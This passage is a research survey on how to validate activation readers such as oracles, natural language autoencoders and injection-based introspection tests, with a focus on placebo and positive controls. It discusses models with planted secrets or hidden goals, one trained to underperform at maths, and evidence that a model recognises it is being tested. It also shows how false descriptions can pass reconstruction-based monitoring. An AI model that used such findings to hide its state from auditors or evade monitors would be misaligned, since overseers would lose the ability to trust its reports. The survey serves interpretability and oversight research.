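Steering changes a model's activations without changing its input. Researchers typically make a steering vector by recording activations on texts that involve a concept and subtracting activations on texts that don't. They add the resulting vector v to the target's activations at one or more layers while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength. A large value makes the model keep bringing up the concept, and a very large one makes it produce nonsense. A small value can change the activations while leaving the reply almost unchanged.

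The pirate experiment of Jakkli and colleagues covered this whole range, with α between 0 and 1. At 0.15, the target still gave an ordinary answer about its day. The oracle detected the vector, but a language model reading the reply did not. The oracle mentioned the sea and described the target as "feeling adventurous and eager to explore new places". By 0.5, the target was writing "Ahoy, matey!", so anyone could have detected the change from the reply. At 1.0, the target kept writing fours, and the oracle returned nothing.

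This is the clearest case in the post of an oracle finding something that the text didn't show. But it covers only one concept, and the post doesn't give the oracle's answers at α = 0, which would show how often it calls an unsteered model adventurous. Steering also doesn't rule out text inversion. A pirate vector makes an activation more like one from a text about pirates, so a tool that turns activations back into text would also mention the sea. The experiment rules out only the target's actual text as the source. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a secret into a model may act much like adding a vector, which would help explain why oracles do so well on models with planted secrets.

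### Asking a model about its own state

Other researchers inject a vector into a model and ask that same model, instead of a separate reader, whether it notices anything. These experiments have better controls than most tests of activation readers, because the obvious objection is that a model may claim to notice something whatever its state.

The design comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. In real trials, Lindsey injected a vector for one of 50 words. Sham trials used the same prompt but no injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word and named the word correctly. Without the ordering rule, a model could infer the injection from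 its own output, for example after writing about oceans.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of real trials. In 100 sham trials, it never claimed to detect anything. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%, so a correct report is at least six or seven times as likely with an injection as without one.

A simpler question gave a higher hit rate but much weaker evidence. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection, but also in 20% of trials without one. Only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, had such high false-alarm rates on the original question that none did better than zero overall.

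Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, shows how extreme this can get. Ferrara altered the activations of eight open models and asked them whether their computation had changed. Mistral 7B said yes in 94.9% of real trials and 89.5% of sham trials. Qwen2.5 7B never said yes in either. A standard measure from research on perception, d′, combines the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

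d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart.

| Model | Hit rate | Sham rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | 0 of 100 | about 1.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.9% | 89.5% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The d′ value for Opus assumes half a false alarm in 100 trials, because a rate of zero would make d′ infinite. The comparison is rough because the interventions differed and Opus also had to name the concept. Even so, Opus, with a 20% hit rate, provides far better evidence than Mistral, with 94.9%. Mistral's small advantage nearly disappeared in a larger set of 3,646 paired trials, where its d′ was 0.022.

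### When the injection itself produces a yes

Sham trials measure how often a model answers "yes" without an injection, so they can't show whether an injection makes it answer "yes" to everything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in Llama 3.1 8B. After adjustment for the model's usual bias towards "no", it seemed to detect strong injections at the first layer with 97.3% accuracy. But the same injections pushed it towards "yes" on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift was 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the control questions, measured in logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its word probabilities.

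The control questions are placebo questions. Lindsey had used them too, and found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions. But a placebo question may need to resemble the real one closely. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment on two very large open models, which gave no false alarms in 30 sham trials for one and 50 for the other. Qwen3 235B reported up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, and showed little bias on simple factual questions. Yet at one of the better settings, in 29% of trials it also said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

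Detection was still more common than these absurd answers at that setting, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something. But it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials, and 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple", a default much like the "book" that one natural language autoencoder kept producing.

A model that detects something may be detecting only that its situation is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushes the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials, even when the instructions explained the difference. Ordinary sham trials would have missed this problem because such trials contain nothing unusual.

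### Holding the model's own words fixed

A steered model can also read its own altered output. Experimenters can rule this out by examining only the first word of the answer, as *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does, or by writing the model's earlier reply themselves.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B processed a fixed exchange, removed the vector, and then asked the model about the injection. The text was the same with and without the injection, so the only evidence of it was in what the model had stored while processing the exchange. The injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt also included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

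The sham rate, the probability of "yes" with nothing injected, depended heavily on the prompt. With a poetic document instead, it was 47%, and an injection lowered it. Injections also changed the answers to some placebo questions. The answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, changed by up to 25.8 percentage points, compared with up to 39.1 for questions about the injection.

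Lindsey used fixed text in a different way. He forced a model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations before the forced answer, the model more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread". Injecting a different word's vector, or injecting the "bread" vector after the answer, did not have the same effect. These two controls make it unlikely that a general disturbance explains the result.

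Asking the model where an injection occurred avoids the bias towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a vector into one of them, and asked which one. They moved the injection through all ten sentences while keeping the text the same. Accuracy reached 88% at the best combination of layer and strength, compared with 10% for guessing, but fell to chance when they injected the vector after about layer 8. A vector added in the early layers may act much like a change to the words, so this is weaker evidence that the model can report on its later processing.

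### Injected pain

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) combined most of these controls. It used a vector that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of sadness, fear and other states. The "pain" vector is named for those descriptions, and the test doesn't depend on whether a model can feel anything. Ferrara added the vector while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked the model whether the change was pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. For comparison, the model answered the same question about the same transcript without the vector, so it had only the text it had written under the vector's influence to go on.

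The main experiment tested three model versions, drawn from two small models, with three wordings and four strengths, for 36 combinations of 120 trials each. The models named pain in only one combination, where Llama 3.1 8B did so in 4 trials, and in 3 when it had only the altered words. The unmodified models gave false alarms in under 1% of sham trials. A larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials, half of which used a version fine-tuned not to deny having feelings.

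Ferrara also kept the vector active while the model answered. At the highest strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports, compared with a sham rate near zero. But the same steered model named pain in 38.3% of cases when it judged the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The gap from the sham rate is therefore not good evidence of success, because the vector was affecting whatever the model wrote about emotions.

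Before fine-tuning, a linear probe at the point where the report begins could already tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered words alone. Ferrara then fine-tuned models to report the injected state, using the same ordinary answer in the transcript under every condition so that only the activations differed. The fine-tuned models named the right state on every held-out task.

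When the text is identical, such a score has to come from the activations, but it doesn't show a general ability to read them. When Ferrara trained models on six vectors and tested them on five new ones, Llama named none of the new states correctly. Qwen2.5 7B named each new state correctly in at most 6% of trials when the question was worded as in training, and it called sadness "pain" every time. It did better with a wording it hadn't been trained on, naming anger in 51% of trials but sadness in only 17.5%. The models may have learned mainly the names of the six training vectors, although training that never rewarded other names could also have discouraged them from using those names. An activation reader trained on a fixed set of steering vectors could also get a perfect score by learning only the names of those vectors.

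## Reconstruction scores and readers trained on false descriptions

A natural language autoencoder has a built-in test. Its reconstructor rebuilds each activation h from the verbalizer's description, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely the result matches h. The description affects the FVE only through the rebuilt vector, so any wording that produces the same vector gets the same score.

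*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* turns this into a short proof. Take a verbalizer V, a reconstructor R, and a reversible rewriting rule σ, such as swapping "doctor" and "patient" wherever they occur. A new verbalizer applies the rule to its descriptions, and a new reconstructor reverses it before reading them:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Each activation's reconstruction is unchanged, and so is the FVE, but anyone who reads the new descriptions as ordinary English will mix up doctors and patients. Even a perfect FVE therefore cannot guarantee that the words have their ordinary meanings. The proof does not show whether, among the systems that training actually produces, those with higher FVE give truer descriptions. In those systems, words keep their ordinary meanings because the first training stage uses descriptions written by Claude and a penalty discourages drift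 from that style. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the first stage in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as FVE rose.

### Placebo tests on the training data

If the first stage supplies the meanings, changing its descriptions should show how much the finished reader depends on them. In 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's released code and a fifth of the original number of documents. Their normal reader reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

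The first version of the test added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. Qwen presumably holds no such view, so the sentence is a placebo claim. After the first stage, the verbalizer reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning then removed it completely in fewer than 100 of about 780 steps. This was probably because descriptions had a 150-token limit, and a sentence that never changes uses up tokens without helping the reconstructor. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into each description. The share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

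Reinforcement learning therefore removes irrelevant content that doesn't vary with the activation, but false claims that do vary could survive because the reconstructor can use them. To test this, the researchers asked Claude to find the features of each text that matter for predicting the next word, then write related nonsense instead. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages.

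| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim is "plausible" here if it is true of the text, since nobody could check claims about the model's computation. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts and gave partial credit.

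At the end of training, 99.3% of the claims from the reader first trained on false descriptions were still implausible, but its FVE was only 0.02 lower than the normal reader's. An auditor who accepted any reader with an FVE above 0.65 would have accepted both. The normal reader also became less accurate as its FVE rose, losing almost two-thirds of its plausible claims.

The experiment used one small model and little data, and larger systems make more accurate claims. For Anthropic's reader of Claude Opus 4.6, a judge found that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% about named entities and 24% about details. The judges and texts differed, so these percentages aren't directly comparable with those for Qwen. But the Opus reader's FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the Qwen reader trained on false descriptions.

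In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four readers that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the readers' claims. This measure penalizes readers for reporting privileged information, because a true statement about an unspoken thought also has no support in the text. Still, many of the claims were plainly wrong, such as those with invented names.

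Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained readers for three open models, an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose along with the reconstruction score, fraction of variance explained (FVE), with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these correlations don't show that better reconstruction causes false claims. But neither result suggests that more training on reconstruction will remove false claims.

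### How false descriptions can rebuild an activation

The Carthage results have two proposed explanations. The first is that a few true words account for most of the score. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that deleting the final paragraph of a description, which covers the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two paragraphs had little effect. A reader trained only on final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

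A text-only control supports this explanation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A reader that received the activations from 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. A system can therefore get much of a good score by copying the end of the text. The reader given 12 tokens' activations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source into its descriptions, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary reader.

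*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested each claim by replacing it with a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Replacing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen reader. The test isn't very sensitive, since a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Changing one claim at a time can also miss information that several claims share. In an informal experiment on Qwen 3.6-27B, replacing all the names, numbers and quotations together lowered FVE by 0.219, while replacing topics and style lowered it by 0.072. About 90% of those specific claims were false, so false details may carry a lot of information.

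The second explanation is that the false claims form a code. If a verbalizer tends to mention fishing villages whenever a text is about textiles, the reconstructor can learn to turn "fishing village" into an activation about textiles. Dingeto trained small systems on template stories in which every fact was known, and showed that such codes can develop. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the verbalizer's output. The share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. A generally worse reconstructor would also have made less use of the true claims.

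For released readers, the evidence of private codes is mixed. *On the Monitorability* similarly swapped the reconstructors for Qwen and Gemma. Gemma's reconstructor recovered more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did, but Qwen's had no such advantage on Qwen's descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly. These tests can detect a code that depends on exact wording, but they would miss one that depends on which false facts appear, because a French translation would still mention the fishing village.

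### Telling a true account from a false one

*On the Monitorability* also tested whether descriptions help someone decide what is true. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and up to eight rivals that changed one or two claims. A judge model read only the reader's description and picked an account. The true account might stand out anyway, so the judge repeated the task with a description from another conversation. The measure is how much of the possible improvement over this placebo the real description achieves:

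gain = (AUC − placebo AUC) / (1 − placebo AUC)

For example, Qwen's descriptions gave an AUC of 0.615 against a placebo AUC of 0.56, which is a gain of 12%. Gemma's descriptions gave a gain of about 25%, and judges that read the transcript gained 92% to 100%. These judges were bound to do better because the transcript contained the answer to every question, but the gap shows how many of its facts the descriptions lose or distort.

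The descriptions were much more useful for identifying the conversation. When the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations, the gains for Qwen were 58% to 74%. A description can therefore help identify the right text but be of little use in choosing between two versions of the text's contents.

### Steering with edited descriptions

The best evidence for these readers comes from interventions. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", it usually rhymed with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break, before the model had written the second line, mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the two reconstructions. About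 half the time, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. Some completions were odd, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

A vector made from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions so that the reward became a penalty, and the resulting vector produced more odd numbers than a random vector did. The edit mentioned neither the desired answer nor odd numbers, so it probably acted on something that influences the choice. The behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

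Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if its prompt had included the statement that even numbers were penalised. The experiment would then show that the reconstructor can turn text into effective vectors, but not that the original description correctly described a belief. A useful placebo would make the same edit to a description of an unrelated activation. If the resulting vector worked just as well, the original description would have contributed little to the effect.

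Arithmetic on activations provides further evidence that descriptions depend on the vector. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* combined activations for words in analogies, such as "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy". Between 80% and 87% of descriptions named the target word, here "Rome", and they rarely mentioned the subtracted word. The target might have come from the added word "Italy" alone, but the rate was still 77% to 82% in cases where that word's activation never produced the target by itself. No text had produced these combined vectors, so the verbalizer couldn't have just been recovering the model's input.

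### Evaluation awareness in tests and real traffic

Auditors would like to know whether a model suspects that someone is testing it, even when it doesn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each Opus 4.6 transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. They can't observe the model's belief directly, so they checked whether the measure changed when the belief should change:

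- On ten of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of these ten, the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.
- Adding a vector for evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations tested, though several differences were within the noise.

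These contrasts rule out a verbalizer that mentions tests by default, because it would have flagged real traffic too. The 4% is a rough estimate, however. It comes from 2 cases out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, and an evaluation with a rate slightly above 5% may not differ from real use. Flagging a transcript for any one of 50 descriptions also magnifies small error rates. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged.

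Comparing the groups can't show that the descriptions reflect a belief, because the groups also differ in their text. A reader that recovered part of a benchmark question and identified its format would produce the same difference between tests and real use, and the same drop when the tests were rewritten to be more realistic. Some flagged descriptions named the format, such as "a complex GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of science questions). Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, so the subject of a text can trigger the measure. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally that any state that responds to artificial prompts would pass all three tests.

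The steering result is less open to this objection, but the steering vector came from comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with one that didn't. The result shows that the verbalizer can report the concept of a test when researchers add it. It would help to compare the verbalizer with a model that only reads the transcript, and to run it on messages from real users who paste in exam questions. If the verbalizer reports a test as often on those messages as on the benchmark, the format probably explains the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

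### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues found that the reconstruction reward can miss true information as well as tolerate false information. In these systems, all activations have length 1. If μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest possible expected error from a single reconstruction of length 1 is

2 − 2|μ|

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but it doesn't improve the verbalizer's reconstruction score. East and west average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the smallest average error is 2 with or without the description.

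Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the real activation and has the reconstructor remove it using the description. If the noisy vector lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is now enough to show that the original pointed east, so it earns a reward. The table compares the two methods, with ordinary reconstruction first in each cell.

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Accuracy on properties of the text | Score for predicting the model's response |
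|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% | 74.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% | 82.4 → 84.8 |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% | 73.6 → 69.6 |

The last column concerns whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Flow-NLA reduces unsupported claims with little loss of usefulness, but most claims still lack support, and the new reward doesn't measure whether claims are true either.

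For the last 50 steps of training, Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model to raise the reward for claims that matched the text or its likely continuations and lower it for false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, but the reader became less sensitive to concepts injected into the target model. When they used this reward throughout training, the reader learned to avoid errors by being vague. Rewarding facts about the text also encourages the reader to report what an auditor can already see, and gives no credit for claims about the model's unspoken state.

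They also built tests closer to an auditor's work, such as whether a description reveals that the model invented a result after a tool failed. This test flagged only about 1% of honest transcripts. In another test, Qwen3-8B usually guessed a writer's age group, historical period or native language better from descriptions than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable reader could find the information there. Every score in their training comparison improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but scores fell for identifying historical periods and for describing how the model solved maths problems. A developer who used FVE to decide when to stop would have trained too long for these tasks.

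### Checking what a description says a state does

Šekrst and Geld argue that these rewards don't separate identifying an activation from explaining its role. A description might identify an activation by saying that it responds to words such as "sorry", and explain its role by saying that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the explanation instead said that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

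Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld therefore attribute the pattern to how close a claim is to the right subject rather than to its truth. The test covered only claims about the text, so it gives no evidence about explanations of what the model was doing.

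They recommend reporting the two kinds of statement separately and labelling an explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. An auditor could edit the explanation, steer the model with the resulting vector and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. A failed prediction could refute some explanations, but by their own argument about the reward experiment, a successful one would still leave several interpretations open.

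Dingeto proposes training the target model instead, so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations and check the descriptions against them. On a small model, Pythia-160M, the probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. When an adversary edited descriptions to include lies but still score well on reconstruction, the probe detected the lies with an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model did little better than chance (0.51). The method can check only facts that the developer chose in advance.

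## Positive controls and information that readers miss

When a reader finds nothing in an activation, the information may be absent or the reader may have missed it. Negative controls can't distinguish these cases, because a reader that never reports anything passes all of them. The experimenter also needs a positive control, a case where the activation is known to contain the information. If the reader fails there too, its failure on the real question isn't evidence that the information is absent. The cause may be the question, the scoring or the reader's training.

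### A question the reader can't handle

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Heejin Jo investigated whether an activation oracle could detect a model's recommendation before the model wrote it. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Qwen3 8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts, even though the car has to be there. As a positive control, Jo first gave the oracle activations that included the written recommendation, so the oracle could succeed just by recovering the text.

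Jo set a pass mark of roughly 10 out of 16 before comparing wordings. With the activations fixed, an open question scored 2, a reworded one 7, and a closed question that offered "walk or drive" 11, so only the last passed. Someone who had tried only the open question would have concluded that the oracle couldn't find the answer, even though its input included the words that gave the answer. Jo suspects that the oracle's training included choosing between two options but nothing like predicting an answer.

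With two options, 11 "walk" answers out of 16 could be luck or a preference for whichever option comes first. Jo therefore asked the closed question about activations from eight unrelated prompts, on subjects such as philosophy and recipes. The oracle answered "drive" 19 times and "walk" 4 times, so it doesn't simply pick the first option. If it answered "walk" 17% of the time by default, the chance of at least 11 out of 16 would be less than 1 in 100,000, but its default may be different for texts about car washes.

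Jo then took activations from just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 attempts that ended in walking, but also in 5 of the 6 that ended in driving. Jo interprets this to mean that the model leans towards walking at first and occasionally corrects itself. But an oracle that answered "walk" whenever it recognised this problem would produce the same pattern. Jo did rule out simple copying, because the oracle still answered "walk" in five of the eight readings where the injected tokens included "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". A better test would use a version of the problem that makes the model lean towards driving, perhaps with the car wash 20 kilometres away.

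### Accuracy, ranking and the sycophancy dispute

Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 20% when the right answer is "yes" and 10% when the right answer is "no". It always answers "no", so its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%, the same as guessing. But its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, so the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends only on how the probabilities rank the cases, is 1.

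This difference is central to a dispute about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues used dilemmas on which Qwen3 32B switched its answer from A to B after a hint that the user preferred B. The model's reasoning defended B without mentioning the user. The oracle had to distinguish ten replies given with the hint from ten given without it, using questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" It showed little signal at most positions and reached an AUC of 0.60 with activations from the whole reply.

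In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues attribute such near-chance results largely to the oracle's tendency to give a default answer. On their sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. It tended to answer "No" whatever the question, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated questions whose correct answer was "Yes" from those whose correct answer was "No" well.

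This explanation doesn't fit the earlier result, because 0.60 was already an AUC. The tasks also aren't fully comparable. Both use the Scruples dataset, but Jakkli and colleagues tested a larger model and used only replies that hid the user's influence. Bauer and colleagues describe their task more broadly, as detecting sycophantic responses. If some of those responses are openly deferential, an oracle could detect them by recovering the text. Running a text-only baseline on both sets would show how much this matters.

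The two figures may not conflict. With ten replies in each group, the 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.35 to 0.85, which includes both chance and 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues also lacked a convincing positive control. A probe they trained on the same activations reached an AUC of only 0.77 on its own training examples. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the oracle missed something, and a score of 0.83 on another task doesn't show that the oracle would have succeeded on theirs.

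AUC is also less sensitive than accuracy to how a question is worded. In the blog version of *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues report that changing "Is this sycophantic?" to "Is this response somewhat sycophantic?" can easily move accuracy by 20 percentage points, while AUC stays fairly stable. A wording that makes "yes" more likely for every item can change many answers without changing how the items are ranked, and AUC depends only on the ranking.

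To act on a ranking, an auditor must decide which score is high enough to investigate, and that takes labelled examples. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets the threshold so that 2% of negative cases trigger an alarm. In its tests, the researchers asked eight models with hidden goals whether they had responded truthfully, and filled in the false answer "Yes" themselves. An oracle then read the activations. At that threshold, it flagged 18 of 282 false answers (6%) for a model that had learned to underperform at maths, and between 13% and 99% for the other seven. The higher rates serve as a positive control because they show that the procedure can work, but the variation between models shows that success on one doesn't guarantee success on another.

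### Answers that repeat

An experimenter can also ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that agree, instead of changing the score. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers for each item of the secret-word task, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. Single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of the ten to agree left 19.4% of the items, and the answers to those were right 94.3% of the time.

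For every 1,000 items, the filter would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them correct. Without it, about 466 answers would be correct, so the filter discards more than half of the correct ones. That is worthwhile for an auditor who will act on a few reliable findings, but a discarded answer isn't evidence that a model has no secret.

Agreement measures how consistent the oracle is, so a default answer can pass the filter. An oracle that answers "the number 10" to every arithmetic problem would always pass. The 94.3% figure comes from a task with known answers, and the filter could do much worse on questions where the oracle has a strong default. Running the same ten-sample procedure on activations from models without the secret would show how often it produces a confident false answer.

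### Oracles with blind spots

A reader's training limits which information it reports. Bauer and colleagues replaced one part of the original training data with questions about what the target model would write next in its reasoning. Another language model wrote these questions so that the earlier text would help little but the activations might contain the answer. The oracle's average score across their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It reached 0.435 when they also changed the layers, the other training text and the injection strength. Some of the earlier failures therefore came from the reader or its settings, though better guessing may account for part of the gain.

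Training can also make an oracle worse at finding one particular thing. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on the activations of models that each hid one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then tested whether an oracle became a specialist in the word hidden by the model it had trained on. These are the results for models that had learned to give hints and had trained only on the word game:

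| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model that hid a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model that hid the same word | 35% | 51% |

Many of the activations came from replies that contained clues, so the 94% is weak evidence that an oracle can read secrets that the text doesn't reveal. It is still a positive control for the other oracles, because it shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the word. The 35% must then be a result of the oracle's training. The blind spot was also specific to the oracle's own word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the moon oracle did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on models that had learned to refuse all requests for the word, and the differences were smaller.

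Bersia and Gaintseva trained a linear probe on the oracles' own activations to find out what happened to the missing word. On prompts that asked for a hint, the probe identified the hidden word about 93% of the time near the oracle's last layers, compared with 20% for guessing. The probe did about as well on the oracle trained on the original model. They conclude that the oracle still represents the word but doesn't turn it into an answer.

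The probe is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because its input was the average of the activations over the tokens of the oracle's own answer. If an oracle regularly writes "tree" when the word is "leaf", a probe can learn to predict "leaf" from "tree" without finding any trace of "leaf" itself. The target's activations reportedly enter the oracle at layer 18, but the probe was already about 98% accurate at layer 4, where it was most likely detecting the answer that the oracle had already written.

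Even so, the result shows that an oracle can score low while relying heavily on the activation. An oracle that always wrote "tree" for leaf and "night" for moon would score 0% on exact matches, but anyone who knew these substitutions could recover the word every time. Injecting a different activation would change the oracle's answers, so it would pass the basic test of whether it uses the activation at all.

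Bersia and Gaintseva found more direct support for their explanation in a further experiment. When they removed the changes that training had made to the oracle's layers 18 to 23, the probability of the missing word partly recovered. Removing the changes to early layers didn't help. The failing oracles were often confident in a wrong word, so an auditor who relied on the oracle's confidence would often get no warning.

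Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot for habits in *Activation oracles significantly underperform*. They trained one oracle on a model that favoured Italian food and another on a model that kept bringing up submarines in military discussions. Each oracle was poor at detecting the habit of the model it was trained on, even in models that had acquired that habit by a different training method. Each detected the other habit about as well as an oracle trained on a model with neither habit.

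Their tentative explanation starts by splitting the activation for a text x into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the model's average activation and δ(x) is the part specific to the text. The oracle's training questions are about the text, so the correct answers depend on δ(x), not μ, and the oracle learns to ignore whatever is always present. If the model has a preference for Italian food throughout the oracle's training, the oracle learns to ignore that too. This explanation is consistent with the results of both studies, but neither tested it directly.

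Most positive controls avoid the problem by accident. Researchers usually train an oracle on an ordinary model, then plant a secret in a copy, so the secret is new to the oracle. But an auditor may not have a version of the model from before an unwanted behavior appeared, particularly if the behavior arose early in training. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle works on the exact model it was trained on.

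### Three acceptance rates

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) defines three rates for judging a test that accepts or rejects scientific claims:

- The null acceptance rate is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the test accepts. It should be low.
- The positive acceptance rate is the share of known genuine candidates that it accepts. It should be high.
- The consequence agreement rate is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the empty ones, that also pass an independent test of what the claim implies.

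For an activation reader, the empty candidates are placebo inputs and the genuine ones are models with planted secrets. Dividing the positive rate by the null rate gives the likelihood ratio of a report. To measure the third rate, the experimenter must change the part of the activation that the report describes and check whether the model's replies change accordingly.

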